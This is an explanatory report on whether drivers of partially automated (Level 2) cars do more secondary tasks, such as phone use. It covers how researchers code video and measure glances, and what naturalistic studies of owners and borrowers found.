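# Secondary tasks and driver attention in partially automated cars

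## What is left for the driver when a car steers and brakes itself?

Partially automated cars hold their lane, their speed and their distance from the car ahead without continuous help from the driver. The driver must still watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Carmakers sell these systems under names such as Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (General Motors), BlueCruise (Ford), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) and Pilot Assist (Volvo). Most manufacturers now offer one in at least some models, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

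A driver who has less to do may turn to other activities. Researchers use the term "secondary task" for any activity that driving does not require, such as texting, eating, or browsing the car's central screen. They want to know whether automation makes these tasks more common, and whether a driver doing one can still catch the system's mistakes.

### Who does what at each level

The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional body of engineers. It divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to events on the road. A system's level depends on which of these tasks it performs and which are left to the driver. Levels 4 and 5 need no human to step in, so only Levels 0 to 3 matter here.

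| Level | Steers | Controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | System or driver | Whichever of the two is not steering | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial automation | System | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | System | Driver, on request |

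The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 system must detect that it is nearing its limits and issue a takeover request, a warning that the driver must resume control, early enough for the driver to respond. Until then the driver need not supervise, though they should still react to an obvious breakdown such as a broken suspension part. SAE International sets no comparable warning requirement for Level 2 systems. A Level 2 system may sound an alert when it reaches a limit or fail without warning, and the driver has to notice in either case.

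A level describes the division of labour that the manufacturer intends. It does not measure skill or depend on what the driver actually does, so someone who ignores the road at Level 1 or 2 still has the role of driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) therefore remains a Level 2 system even though some owners use it for 95% of their trips, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out.

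Level 3 has not displaced supervised driving. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW is leaving its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series because too few customers want it. General Motors plans an "eyes-off" version of Super Cruise for 2028, according to St. John and Householder (2026) in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*. Meanwhile, Level 2 is spreading to harder driving. Levin writes in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford's next BlueCruise will handle interchanges and merges from on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision, and that Ford wants to extend it to whole trips.

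### What the car senses and controls

Level 2 combines two functions, each of which is Level 1 on its own. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, typically with radar, a camera or both, and controls the throttle and brakes to hold the speed and following distance the driver has chosen. Lane centering uses a camera to find the lane markings and steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of the lane.

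Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance do not count as driving automation under the SAE standard, because they intervene only momentarily. Usage is loose, however. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, use "Lane Keep Assist" for the steering half of a Level 2 system, so readers have to check whether a given study means continuous steering or occasional corrections.

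Drivers can find it hard to tell where these functions stop working. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, describes the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise version 1.0 in detail. Above 65 mph, the car's ACC does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford made this choice because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can produce false detections, and hard braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind.

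A car that slows to a halt while the sensors are tracking it does not meet that definition of stationary, so an owner could watch the Mach-E respond properly to slowing traffic for months without discovering the gap. Ford does not mention the 65 mph rule in the owner's manual. The emergency brake may not help either, since Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to brake for a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

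### Hands on the wheel, or only eyes on the road

Some Level 2 systems require the driver to hold the wheel. Hands-free systems drop that requirement on certain roads but still require the driver to look ahead. The 2022 Mach-E has both modes. Its hands-required mode works on any type of road at up to 113 mph. It checks for turning force on the wheel and shows a first visual warning after 15 seconds without any. Hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways that meet Ford's mapping and lane criteria, at up to 80 mph, and monitors the driver with a camera aimed at the face. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car returns to hands-required mode, which has its own icon on the instrument panel.

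A sensor in the steering wheel cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone. A hands-free system monitors this with a camera, which has its own limits, but the system also leaves both of the driver's hands free to hold a phone.

Systems also differ in how they respond when the driver steers a little. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that, in the versions it covers, BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on through small corrections within the lane, whereas Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centering the car. Only the first two therefore let the driver share the steering instead of doing all or none of it.

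### Eyes, hands and thought

Secondary tasks place different demands on the driver. Typing a message takes the eyes, at least one hand, and some thought. Reaching for a bottle takes a hand and perhaps a quick look. A hands-free phone call occupies the mind but leaves the eyes and hands free, so it is hard to spot on video. Researchers pay most attention to visual-manual tasks, which need both eyes and hands. Level 2 automation takes over much of the hands' work, but it still depends on the driver to watch the road, and a task that now feels manageable can take the driver's eyes away from it.

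Task categories can differ between studies, even when the same team runs them. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) coded video from drivers who had borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. Their visual-manual category included phones, the car's own controls, eating, grooming, reading and handling objects. In an earlier study, the team had grouped eating and grooming with voice-based tasks, so the totals from the two studies are not directly comparable.

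Visual-manual tasks took up 13.4%, 11.8% and 22.6% of the time in three successive groups of drivers, with manual and automated driving pooled, on highways at more than 25 mph. Most of the excess in the third group came from holding a phone, which those drivers did 9.0% of the time. They manipulated it only 0.5% of the time, and were not necessarily looking at it while they held it. The group had nine people, so one or two who habitually held a phone could also have produced much of the difference.

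### Why watching is harder than driving

In manual driving, a driver who looks down for too long soon finds the car drifting toward the line, corrects it, and keeps the next glance shorter. Lane centering and ACC remove that feedback. They keep the car where it should be whether or not the driver is looking, so nearly every long glance at a screen ends without consequence. The driver must still detect the rare occasions when the system makes a mistake, but no longer has the continuous work that used to keep his or her eyes on the road.

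The NTSB investigated a crash of this kind. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph, or about 67 metres every two seconds, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A Chevrolet ahead changed lanes quickly, revealing a Honda stopped in the center lane. Investigators judged that the Ford driver was distracted by the infotainment screen and overreliant on the automation. Neither the Ford driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda, and the Honda's driver died.

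In the 1940s, long before cars could steer themselves, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals caught fewer of them after the first half hour. He studied the problem because radar operators were missing echoes. Monotony lowers alertness, and reliability adds a further difficulty, often called complacency. Each uneventful hour gives the driver a reason to trust the system more and check it less, and most of the time that reasoning is sound. A driver who has only been watching is also slower to understand a situation and respond to it. Mueller cites experiments in which some drivers saw a hazard but did not act because they expected the car to deal with it.

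A better Level 2 system can be harder to supervise because its rarer errors give the driver fewer reminders to pay attention. A driver whose car errs once a year instead of once a week gets almost no reminders, but must be just as ready when an error happens.

It is less certain how strongly these findings apply on real roads, because much of the evidence for boredom and fatigue comes from simulators, where participants often cannot do what a tired driver would do, such as put on music or have a snack. Cooper and colleagues recorded 30 commuters over six to eight weeks and found no significant rise in visible fatigue or fidgeting with automation on. Some researchers have proposed secondary tasks as a remedy for drowsiness. Several studies have found that drivers take on more of these tasks under automation, but this does not necessarily make driving more dangerous.

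### Four ways to study drivers

**Simulators** allow researchers to stage a failure at the same second for every participant and let it end in a crash. General Motors, for example, puts volunteers in a real Cadillac Lyriq surrounded by a 360-degree projection and records their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress. Researchers change only one thing between conditions, so they can identify what caused a difference in behavior. But nobody in a simulator can get hurt, and researchers can learn little in an hour about habits that take weeks to form.

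Test tracks put people in a moving car with real braking and real delays, and researchers can repeat the same event for each participant. But safety limits the events they can stage, the traffic is artificial, and participants have good reason to suspect something is about to happen.

**Field trials with loaned cars** take place on public roads over weeks, so they can show how behavior changes as drivers get used to the system. However, their samples are small and their conditions are hard to control. Reagan and colleagues had two Volvos and 29 drivers, and collected data from November 2016 to May 2019. In that period, the dealer installed two software updates that the researchers had not asked for. The first kept automated steering active in places where it had cut out before, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. The third group of drivers also received different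 training, which stressed the benefits of the systems. When that group behaved differently, the software, the training or the individual drivers could have been the reason.

Naturalistic recordings of owners come closest to ordinary life because people drive their own cars, with their own phones and habits. A large enough study will also capture real crashes. But owners decide when to switch the automation on. If they mostly use it on easy stretches of highway, and also mostly pick up their phones there, automation and phone use will be correlated even if neither causes the other. This concern is realistic, since Cooper and colleagues found that drivers preferred manual control in demanding conditions.

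Their own design deals with part of this by comparing each person's driving with and without automation on the same commute. They lent participants cars of five models from the 2017 to 2019 model years, including two Teslas and a Cadillac with Super Cruise, and told them to leave the automation off one day a week. This is a clever compromise, but the participants were new to Level 2 and had been told to use it as often as they felt comfortable. They may not resemble people who paid for the system and have had it for years.

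### How to read an odds ratio

Many of these studies report their results as odds ratios. Suppose a researcher samples 100 moments of manual driving and finds the driver on the phone in 10 of them. The odds of phone use are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. In 100 moments with automation on, the driver is on the phone in 20, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means less phone use with automation.

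Phone use in this example doubled, so "2.25 times as likely" would slightly overstate the increase. The overstatement is much larger for common behaviors. If a behavior rises from 50% to 75% of moments, the odds ratio is 3, but the behavior is only 1.5 times as frequent. It helps to check the raw percentages as well as the odds ratio.

With 100 moments in each condition, the 95% confidence interval around 2.25 (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from just under 1 to about 5, so even an apparent doubling could be due to chance. That calculation assumes the moments are independent. The true uncertainty is greater when the hundred moments come from the same ten people, because someone who is texting now is probably still texting a second later.

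## How do researchers measure whether a driver is doing something else?

Researchers in this field identify secondary tasks by watching video of drivers, and they calculate odds ratios from what they record. They have to choose which stretches of video to watch, what counts as a task, and when a task begins and ends. These choices can easily double or halve the percentage they report.

### From camera to code

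Cars in naturalistic studies carry several cameras, typically aimed at the driver's face, the hands, the instrument panel and the road. These record far more video than anyone could watch. For *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) had a year of driving from 50 people in their own cars and four weeks from each of 120 people in study cars. The researchers sampled short stretches, called epochs, and analysts coded only those.

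Analysts need a manual so that they all count the same things. The manual for SHRP 2, a large American naturalistic driving study, is the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015). It lets analysts record up to four secondary tasks per epoch and defines when each kind of task starts and ends. Without these definitions, one analyst might time a phone task from when the driver reaches for the phone, and another from when the driver first looks at it.

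Some driver behaviors are hard to identify from video. In February 2015 the institute deleted the category "Cognitive, other" from the manual. It also merged hands-free phone calls with talking or singing to oneself, under the label "audience unknown", because moving lips look much the same in both. It kept the separate phone category for future studies with the resources to code it properly.

Researchers also set rules about time and picture quality. In the Pilot Assist field trials, for example, Reagan and colleagues filmed at 30 frames a second, kept one data point per second, ignored behavior shorter than half a second, and discarded video too dark to read, which leaves night driving underrepresented. One data point per second is enough to record a phone call, but it cannot distinguish a 1.6-second glance from a 2.3-second one, so glance studies need a much finer time scale.

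### Do two coders see the same thing?

Researchers check their coders by having two of them code the same video. The two can agree on most of the video even when they often disagree about phone use. In an invented example, each coder marks 50 of 1,000 seconds as phone use, but only 30 of those seconds are the same. They also agree that 930 seconds show no phone use, so they match on 960 seconds, or 96%, although each coder left unmarked 40% of the phone use that the other found.

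Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 5% of seconds at random would agree 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the time. If the coders agree on 96% of seconds, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Raw agreement overstates coders' reliability most when the behavior is rare, as phone use often is.

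A high kappa does not prove that the codes are right, because two people who learned from the same manual can make the same mistake. Coders may also have a stake in the result. The *Visual-Manual NHTSA Driver Distraction Guidelines for In-Vehicle Electronic Devices*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2013), recommend that several coders time the same glances to see whether they get the same durations, and that none of them be closely involved in developing the device under test.

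### Finding a fair comparison

The percentage of time drivers spend on secondary tasks with automation on is hard to interpret without a figure for comparable driving with it off. For the 50 owners, Dunn and colleagues paired each epoch of active automation with one in which the same driver had the same system available but switched off. They matched the pairs on day of the week, time of day and speed, and took no more than one baseline epoch from any trip. This partly guards against the problem of owners using automation mainly on easy journeys, but traffic can still differ greatly between two stretches driven at the same speed and hour.

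For the 120 people in study cars, the researchers instead sampled every period when the automation was on, the car was traveling above 40 mph, and lane markings were visible. This gave them far more epochs but didn't control for differences between drivers or situations.

Results on speeding differed between the two datasets. Among the owners, 17.5% of epochs with Level 2 available but off contained errors of judgment, a category that includes driving at least 10 mph over the limit, compared with 11% of epochs with it on. In the study cars, speeding was significantly more common with Level 2 on than with no system active. Sampling may explain some of the discrepancy, but the drivers and cars were also different. When speeding is the outcome, matching on speed also removes part of the difference the researchers want to measure.

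### Which tasks, and out of what?

Changing only the list of tasks that researchers count can change how two groups compare. In the Pilot Assist trials, the third group's share of time on visual-manual tasks was 1.7 times the first group's. If only tasks involving phones and the car's own controls count, the third group's share is 14.4% and the first group's is 5.4%, a ratio of 2.7.

Rates of secondary tasks can differ between populations even when researchers use a single list of tasks. *The UDrive dataset* (2017) covers 87 drivers and about 167 hours of driving in four European countries. Its list includes phone use, smoking, talking and singing, and the national figures for secondary tasks ranged from 1.9% to 19.4%. A difference between an American study of automation and a European study of manual driving could therefore have nothing to do with automation.

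The result also depends on the denominator. In an invented example, two people each drive for an hour, and a coder marks each 20-second clip in which any task appears.

| Measure | Driver A: twelve 10-second tasks | Driver B: two 3-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 12 | 2 |
| Share of time | 3.3% | 10% |
| Share of clips with a task | about 10% | about 11% |

Driver A does six times as many tasks as Driver B, but Driver B spends three times as much total time on them, and the two look almost the same in the sampled clips. Clips overrepresent short tasks relative to their duration, because a 20-second clip catches part of a 10-second task if it starts at any point in a 30-second window. All of these figures are correct, but readers could draw opposite conclusions depending on which one they see. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn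 and colleagues (2026) therefore analyze frequency, duration and proportion of time as separate outcomes.

### Measuring glances

Researchers also time glances, because task codes do not record where the driver was looking. A driver can hold a phone for a minute without glancing at it, or stare at the central screen without touching it. To time glances, researchers either code video of the driver's face or use an eye tracker, a camera system that estimates the direction of gaze.

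For example, a hypothetical driver looks at the road for 3.0 seconds, a phone for 1.5, the road for 0.5, the phone for 2.5, the road for 1.0, the phone for 1.5 and the road for 2.0. The total period T is 12 seconds. The driver makes n = 3 off-road glances, lasting d₁ = 1.5, d₂ = 2.5 and d₃ = 1.5 seconds, for a total of 5.5 seconds.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with eyes on the road | (T − sum of all d) / T | 6.5 / 12 = 54% |
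| Mean off-road glance | (sum of all d) / n | 5.5 / 3 = 1.83 s |
| Longest off-road glance | largest d | 2.5 s |
| Share of glances over 2 seconds | (number of d above 2 s) / n | 1 / 3 = 33% |
| Total eyes-off-road time for the task | sum of all d | 5.5 s |

The mean glance duration can be moderate even when one glance lasts 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 78 metres. Total eyes-off-road time depends on the task as well as the driver, because even brief glances can add up to many seconds over a long task.

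Small differences in definition affect all of these numbers. The eyes take time to move from road to phone, and coders have to assign that time to one glance or the other. *Comparing Three Methods of Eye-Glance Transition Coding* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2016) tests three ways of coding these transitions, because studies that code them differently are hard to compare. Checking a mirror also takes the eyes off the road ahead, but it is part of driving. Dunn and colleagues report total time looking away from the road separately from time looking at things unrelated to driving.

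### Where the 2-second and 12-second limits come from

Many studies count glances over 2 seconds, and NHTSA's guidelines use the same limit. The guidelines are voluntary and cover equipment that carmakers build into the car, not phones. To test a task, 24 people each perform it once in a simulator while following another car at 50 mph. The task passes if at least 21 of the 24 meet each of these criteria:

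- no more than 15% of their off-road glances last longer than 2 seconds
- their mean off-road glance is 2 seconds or less
- their total eyes-off-road time is 12 seconds or less

The hypothetical driver would meet all three criteria. NHTSA rounds the 15% allowance up, so a driver who looks away only three times is allowed one long glance.

The 2-second limit is based on crash risk. In an analysis of the 100-Car Study, an early naturalistic study, looking away for up to 2 seconds had little effect on the risk of a crash or near-crash, but looking away for longer raised it significantly. Drivers in that study steered for themselves, so the limit may not apply unchanged to a car that keeps its own lane. In such a car, a driver who looks away for longer is less likely to drift but may still miss a hazard.

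NHTSA based its 12-second limit on how long drivers look away from the road while tuning a radio. It had adopted the carmakers' principle that no secondary task should distract drivers more than manual radio tuning, which society has long accepted. In a simulator built around a 2010 Toyota Prius, 90 people tuned the radio 541 times. On each person's first attempt, the 85th percentile of total eyes-off-road time was 11.97 seconds, meaning that 85% of people looked away for no longer than that in total. In a test-track study of 43 people, the figure was 12.1 seconds.

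Carmakers had started from the same task and reached 20 seconds. They had no direct measurements of total time, so they multiplied the 85th percentile for glance length (1.9 seconds, rounded to 2) by the 85th percentile for the number of glances (9.4, rounded to 10). But few people are near the top of both ranges, and someone who takes long glances probably needs fewer of them. NHTSA redid the calculation by combining an average for one quantity with the 85th percentile for the other. This gave estimates of 10.34, 13.54 and 13.11 seconds, with a mean of 12.33.

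Toyota objected that NHTSA had shown no safety benefit from cutting the limit from 20 seconds to 12. The correction to the arithmetic is convincing, but Toyota's objection was reasonable, because the 12-second limit is based on a view of what society tolerates, not a measured jump in crash risk. Published limits still conflict. A review for the European Commission found one source that recommended a total of 15 seconds and another that recommended 20.

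Mercedes-Benz argued that there is no need to measure glances if a driver demonstrably keeps the lane and a steady gap to the car ahead. NHTSA replied that glances, unlike lane and gap keeping, have an established link to crash risk. Partial automation strengthens NHTSA's argument because the car now keeps the lane and the gap wherever the driver is looking.

### Keeping count of earlier glances

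The measures in the glance table don't depend on the order of the invented driver's glances. But a 1.5-second look at a phone is probably riskier right after another one than after a long look at the road. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, describe an algorithm called AttenD that takes earlier glances into account.

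The AttenD algorithm keeps an "attention buffer" that holds at most 2 seconds. The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the relevant field of view, roughly what is visible through the windows within a 90-degree circle ahead. When the driver looks back, it refills after a delay of 0.1 seconds, which allows time for the eyes to refocus and attention to return to the road. If the driver looks at a mirror or the speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after one second. When the buffer is empty, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

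Readers can run a simplified version by hand on the invented driver. It starts full, drains and refills by one second every second, and has no delay or grace period.

| Time | Looking at | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3.0 s | Road | stays at 2.0 |
| 3.0–4.5 s | Phone | falls to 0.5 |
| 4.5–5.0 s | Road | rises to 1.0 |
| 5.0–7.5 s | Phone | reaches 0 at 6.0 s and stays there |
| 7.5–8.5 s | Road | rises to 1.0 |
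| 8.5–10.0 s | Phone | reaches 0 at 9.5 s and stays there |
| 10.0–12.0 s | Road | rises to 2.0 |

The buffer is empty from 6.0 to 7.5 seconds and again from 9.5 to 10.0. The first and last looks at the phone are equally long, but of these two only the last empties the buffer, because the driver had not looked at the road long enough beforehand to refill it. A rule against single glances over 2 seconds would catch only the middle look, and not until 7.0 seconds. With AttenD's 0.1-second delay, the buffer would run out at 5.9 and 9.4 seconds instead.

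The refill rate is a design choice. In this version, half a second of looking at the road allows half a second of looking at the phone, but a driver may need to look at the road for longer to understand busy traffic.

Kircher and colleagues compared AttenD with an older measure, percent road center, which is the share of gaze points that fall within a small circle around the direction the driver looks in most often. An earlier algorithm by Trent Victor issued a visual distraction warning when this share fell below 58% over one minute. The invented driver scores 54% over 12 seconds, assuming that every look at the road falls inside the circle. But if the driver looked only at the road for the other 48 seconds of that minute, the score would be 91% and the algorithm would give no warning, because long windows average out short bursts of distraction.

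The two measures were correlated in the field test, which is reassuring but does not show that either is correct. Kircher and colleagues note that distraction has no generally accepted "ground truth" to test the measures against. The test also included only seven drivers of a 2007 Saab 9-3, who were unusually easy to track because they were recruited on condition that they had no glasses, beard or heavy mascara.

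Later studies have not settled what such an algorithm should include. Kircher and colleagues found that speed had little effect on glance patterns and thought an algorithm could ignore it. But *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* compared four buffer-based algorithms with ratings from video of 24 drivers, and the best one used both speed and detailed glance locations.

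### Did the driver look where it mattered?

Most of these measures treat straight ahead as the right place to look. That works poorly at a junction, in a sharp bend, or before a lane change. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver about to go straight across an intersection who glances right, where a cyclist happens to be riding away.

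When a driver glances right toward a cyclist, a coder who records only direction enters "right", which may count as eyes off the road. A coder who records targets enters "bicyclist", even though the cyclist doesn't affect what the driver is about to do. The driver was probably checking for traffic from the right, which would have been necessary even on an empty road. Ahlström and colleagues want coders to record the purpose of the glance.

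Researchers who use the theory of minimum required attention (MiRA) first use the traffic rules, the lines of sight and the driver's route to work out which areas the driver has to check in a given situation, and on which stretch of road. The driver counts as attentive only if they check all of those areas sufficiently and in time, so a driver who misses one counts as inattentive even while looking at the road ahead. An attentive driver may use any spare capacity for something else.

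If the invented driver was passing an on-ramp during those 12 seconds, MiRA would require a check for merging traffic, but the driver never looked at a mirror or to the side. Shorter glances at the phone would not have met that requirement. Level 2 arguably also requires the driver to check the icon that shows whether the automation is still on.

*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* (Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, 2021) extends AttenD with more buffers. According to *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*, each relevant place, such as the windshield, a side window or a mirror, has its own buffer, and the rates at which the buffers fill and empty can change with the situation. For example, drivers need to check the sides and mirrors more when they are on an on-ramp, and the speedometer less at lower speeds. If any buffer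 runs empty, the algorithm classifies the driver as inattentive.

MiRA reflects what attention means in driving better than timing does, but it is much harder to apply. Coders have to infer a driver's reasons, which leaves more room for disagreement. Nobody has a straightforward way to decide how much looking is enough. Drivers also take in a lot of information through peripheral vision, which eye trackers cannot measure.

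### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

None of the measures in the glance table can detect that a driver who stares ahead is working out a tax bill. The driver's eyes are on the road 100% of the time, there are no off-road glances, and the AttenD buffer stays full. MiRA does not solve this problem either, because people can look straight at something without taking it in.

In several studies, drivers doing a demanding mental task concentrated their gaze on the middle of the road and checked their mirrors less. Victor's algorithm therefore treats a percent road center above 92% as a sign of cognitive distraction, so a driver's score can be too high as well as too low.

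*Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) tested gaze-based signs of distraction with 29 people in a simulator. Each person made six drives in varying traffic. In three of them, a voice read out two-digit additions for the driver to solve aloud. Participants could switch adaptive cruise control (ACC) on and off as they liked. The researchers analyzed about five minutes of highway driving from each drive.

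Over whole drives, percent road center was lower in drives with arithmetic (73.3%) than in those without (76.1%), the opposite of the usual finding. Halin and colleagues then separated the seconds spent calculating from the gaps in between. Drivers did narrow their gaze while calculating. Its horizontal spread averaged between 6.6 and 7.3 degrees across the three traffic levels, compared with 8.1 to 8.4 degrees in the gaps. They looked around more between sums, perhaps to catch up on the traffic, so the whole-drive average combined two opposite effects.

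These differences are small compared with the variation between drivers. Percent road center differed by less than 3 points between drives with and without arithmetic, while its standard deviation was about 13 points. Researchers therefore could not use any cutoff on that measure to tell reliably whether a given driver was doing arithmetic.

Percent road center changed more with ACC than with the arithmetic task, at 75.8% with ACC on and 71.9% with it off. A detector tuned on manual driving could therefore wrongly report a change in mental state when the driver has only switched on automation. ACC may not have caused the difference, because participants chose when to use it and may have done so on easier stretches of road. The result also may not extend to Level 2. Halin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which gaze spread out more under Level 2 than in manual driving, and suggest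 that their own participants kept looking ahead because they still had to steer.

*Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* (2022) uses changes in the timing of drivers' glances at the dashboard. The method was developed for manual driving, but drivers have less reason to check the speedometer when the car holds its own speed.

### Letting software do the coding

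Human coding is slow, so researchers use software where they can. In the Pilot Assist trials, software read the icons on the instrument panel to determine whether the automation was on, while people coded what the driver was doing. The icons are easier to code than driver behavior because they look the same on every trip.

Software for coding driver behavior generally learns from images or clips that people have labelled. Some programs sort single images by where the driver is looking, as in *Gaze Zone Classification for Driving Studies Using YOLOv8 Image Classification* (2024). Recognizing a task usually takes more than one image, because a driver with a hand near the face could be eating, phoning or scratching an ear. Bergström (2024), in *Behavioral Detection of Actions Over Time*, therefore uses behavior over time to detect tasks such as texting.

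No single error rate describes these systems. Research teams use different metrics, often keep their data private, and often record it in conditions unlike ordinary driving. Accuracy also tends to drop with drivers, cars or lighting that were not in the software's training data.

Even a low error rate can distort a study of rare behavior. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 95% of the seconds in which a driver uses a phone and wrongly flags 5% of all other seconds. If the true share of phone use is 5%, the measured share is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, and half of the flagged seconds are false alarms. If automation then doubles true phone use to 10%, the measured share rises to 14%, an increase of only about half.

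Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the reported share and dividing the result by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For the second figure, that gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%, the true value. But the error rates must come from the same kind of driving as the data being corrected. Drivers hold their hands differently when the car steers, and if a classifier more often mistakes a hand resting in the lap for one holding a phone, it will overstate phone use under automation.

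## Do drivers on real roads do more secondary tasks when automation is on?

Owners of partially automated cars do more secondary tasks with the automation on than with it off. People who borrow such a car for a few weeks do about as many with it on as with it off, or slightly fewer, though this may change once they have used the system for several hours.

Most of this evidence comes from two groups of drivers, one in their own cars and one in borrowed cars, whom the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute recorded around Washington, D.C., between 2016 and 2018. Several papers reanalyze the same recordings, so they do not independently confirm one another. Cooper and colleagues studied a separate sample of commuters in Utah, with a stronger comparison between automated and manual driving.

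### The owners

Dunn and colleagues (2019) published the owners' results in a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by North American motoring clubs. They used data from 30 of the 50 owners because, in some cars, differences in dashboard design made it hard for software to detect whether the automation was on. Twelve of the 30 drove Teslas, mostly a 2015 or 2016 Model S. The others drove 2014 to 2017 models from Acura, Chrysler, Ford, Honda, Hyundai and Jeep.

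Owners were doing at least one secondary task in 47% of 200 ten-second clips when Level 2 automation was available but off, and in 58% of clips when it was on (odds ratio 1.54, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.30). Visual-manual tasks rose from 24% to 32% of clips. Tasks that mainly occupy the mind, such as talking to a passenger or on a hands-free phone, fell from about 20% to 17%, which could be due to chance.

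For all tasks that need the eyes, the hands or both, the odds ratio was 1.81. Visual-manual tasks, the most common kind among the owners, became about a third more frequent with the systems on. In a short summary, Dunn and colleagues write that experienced drivers were "almost two times as likely" to drive distracted with the systems on, but this treats an odds ratio as a ratio of frequencies.

The owners also looked away more, according to the glance data in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety report. The borrowers' figures are in the last two columns.

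| Measure | Owners, Level 2 off | Owners, Level 2 on | Borrowers, no automation on | Borrowers, Level 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with any secondary task | 47% | 58% | 69% | 60% |
| Time with eyes off the road | 13.0% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Time looking at things unrelated to driving | 4.4% | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Off-road glances over 2 seconds | 0.2% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |

The owners' long glances appear to have increased more than twentyfold, but 0.2% of the glances in those clips is about one glance. The increase is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The rise in time spent looking at things unrelated to driving is more informative because it does not depend on a handful of events.

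Several of the owners' cars steered only to correct a drift toward a lane line, which SAE International does not count as Level 2. The Teslas had lane centering. Their drivers showed no particular difference in secondary tasks between automation on and off, but with it on, 9.3% of their glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than 2 seconds, compared with 6.7% for the owners as a whole. With only 12 Tesla drivers, neither result is firm. Still, the evidence that owners do more secondary tasks with automation on is weakest for the cars that clearly steered themselves, where it is most needed.

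A smaller analysis of 148 samples from 19 of the owners found a similar pattern to the main one. With the systems on, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to be browsing on a phone.

### The borrowers

Each of the 120 borrowers drove a 2015 Infiniti Q50, a 2015 Tesla Model S (software version 8.0), a 2016 Mercedes-Benz E350, a 2016 Volvo XC90 or a 2017 Audi Q7. Most had little or no experience with driving automation.

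Russell, Blanco and colleagues coded 15-second clips from this group for NHTSA (*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 2018). Drivers were doing a secondary task in 65.4% of clips with no automation on and 59.5% with both steering and speed control on. After the researchers adjusted for traffic, weather, road type and differences between drivers, the effect of automation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0506). Dunn and colleagues found a significant drop, from 69% to 60%, in a somewhat larger set of clips from the same people.

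The percentages for single tasks show where the difference lies:

| Task | No automation on | Steering and speed control on |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger in the next seat | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| Hands-free phone call | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| Browsing on a phone | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Holding a phone | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Texting | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Much of the drop comes from drivers talking less. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety analysis supports this: borrowers had significantly lower odds of doing a mainly mental task with Level 2 on than in manual driving, but there was no significant difference for tasks that need the eyes or hands. Perhaps they talked less because they were concentrating on an unfamiliar system. Texting was too rare to draw conclusions from, occurring in 0.4% of the 1,295 automated clips, or about five.

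Coders also counted "adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel" as a secondary task and found it in nearly 18% of the automated clips. The category covers the display behind the wheel and unidentified controls on the central screen. In some of these clips the driver was probably supervising the automation, because the instrument panel in these cars shows whether the automation is on and what following distance the driver has set.

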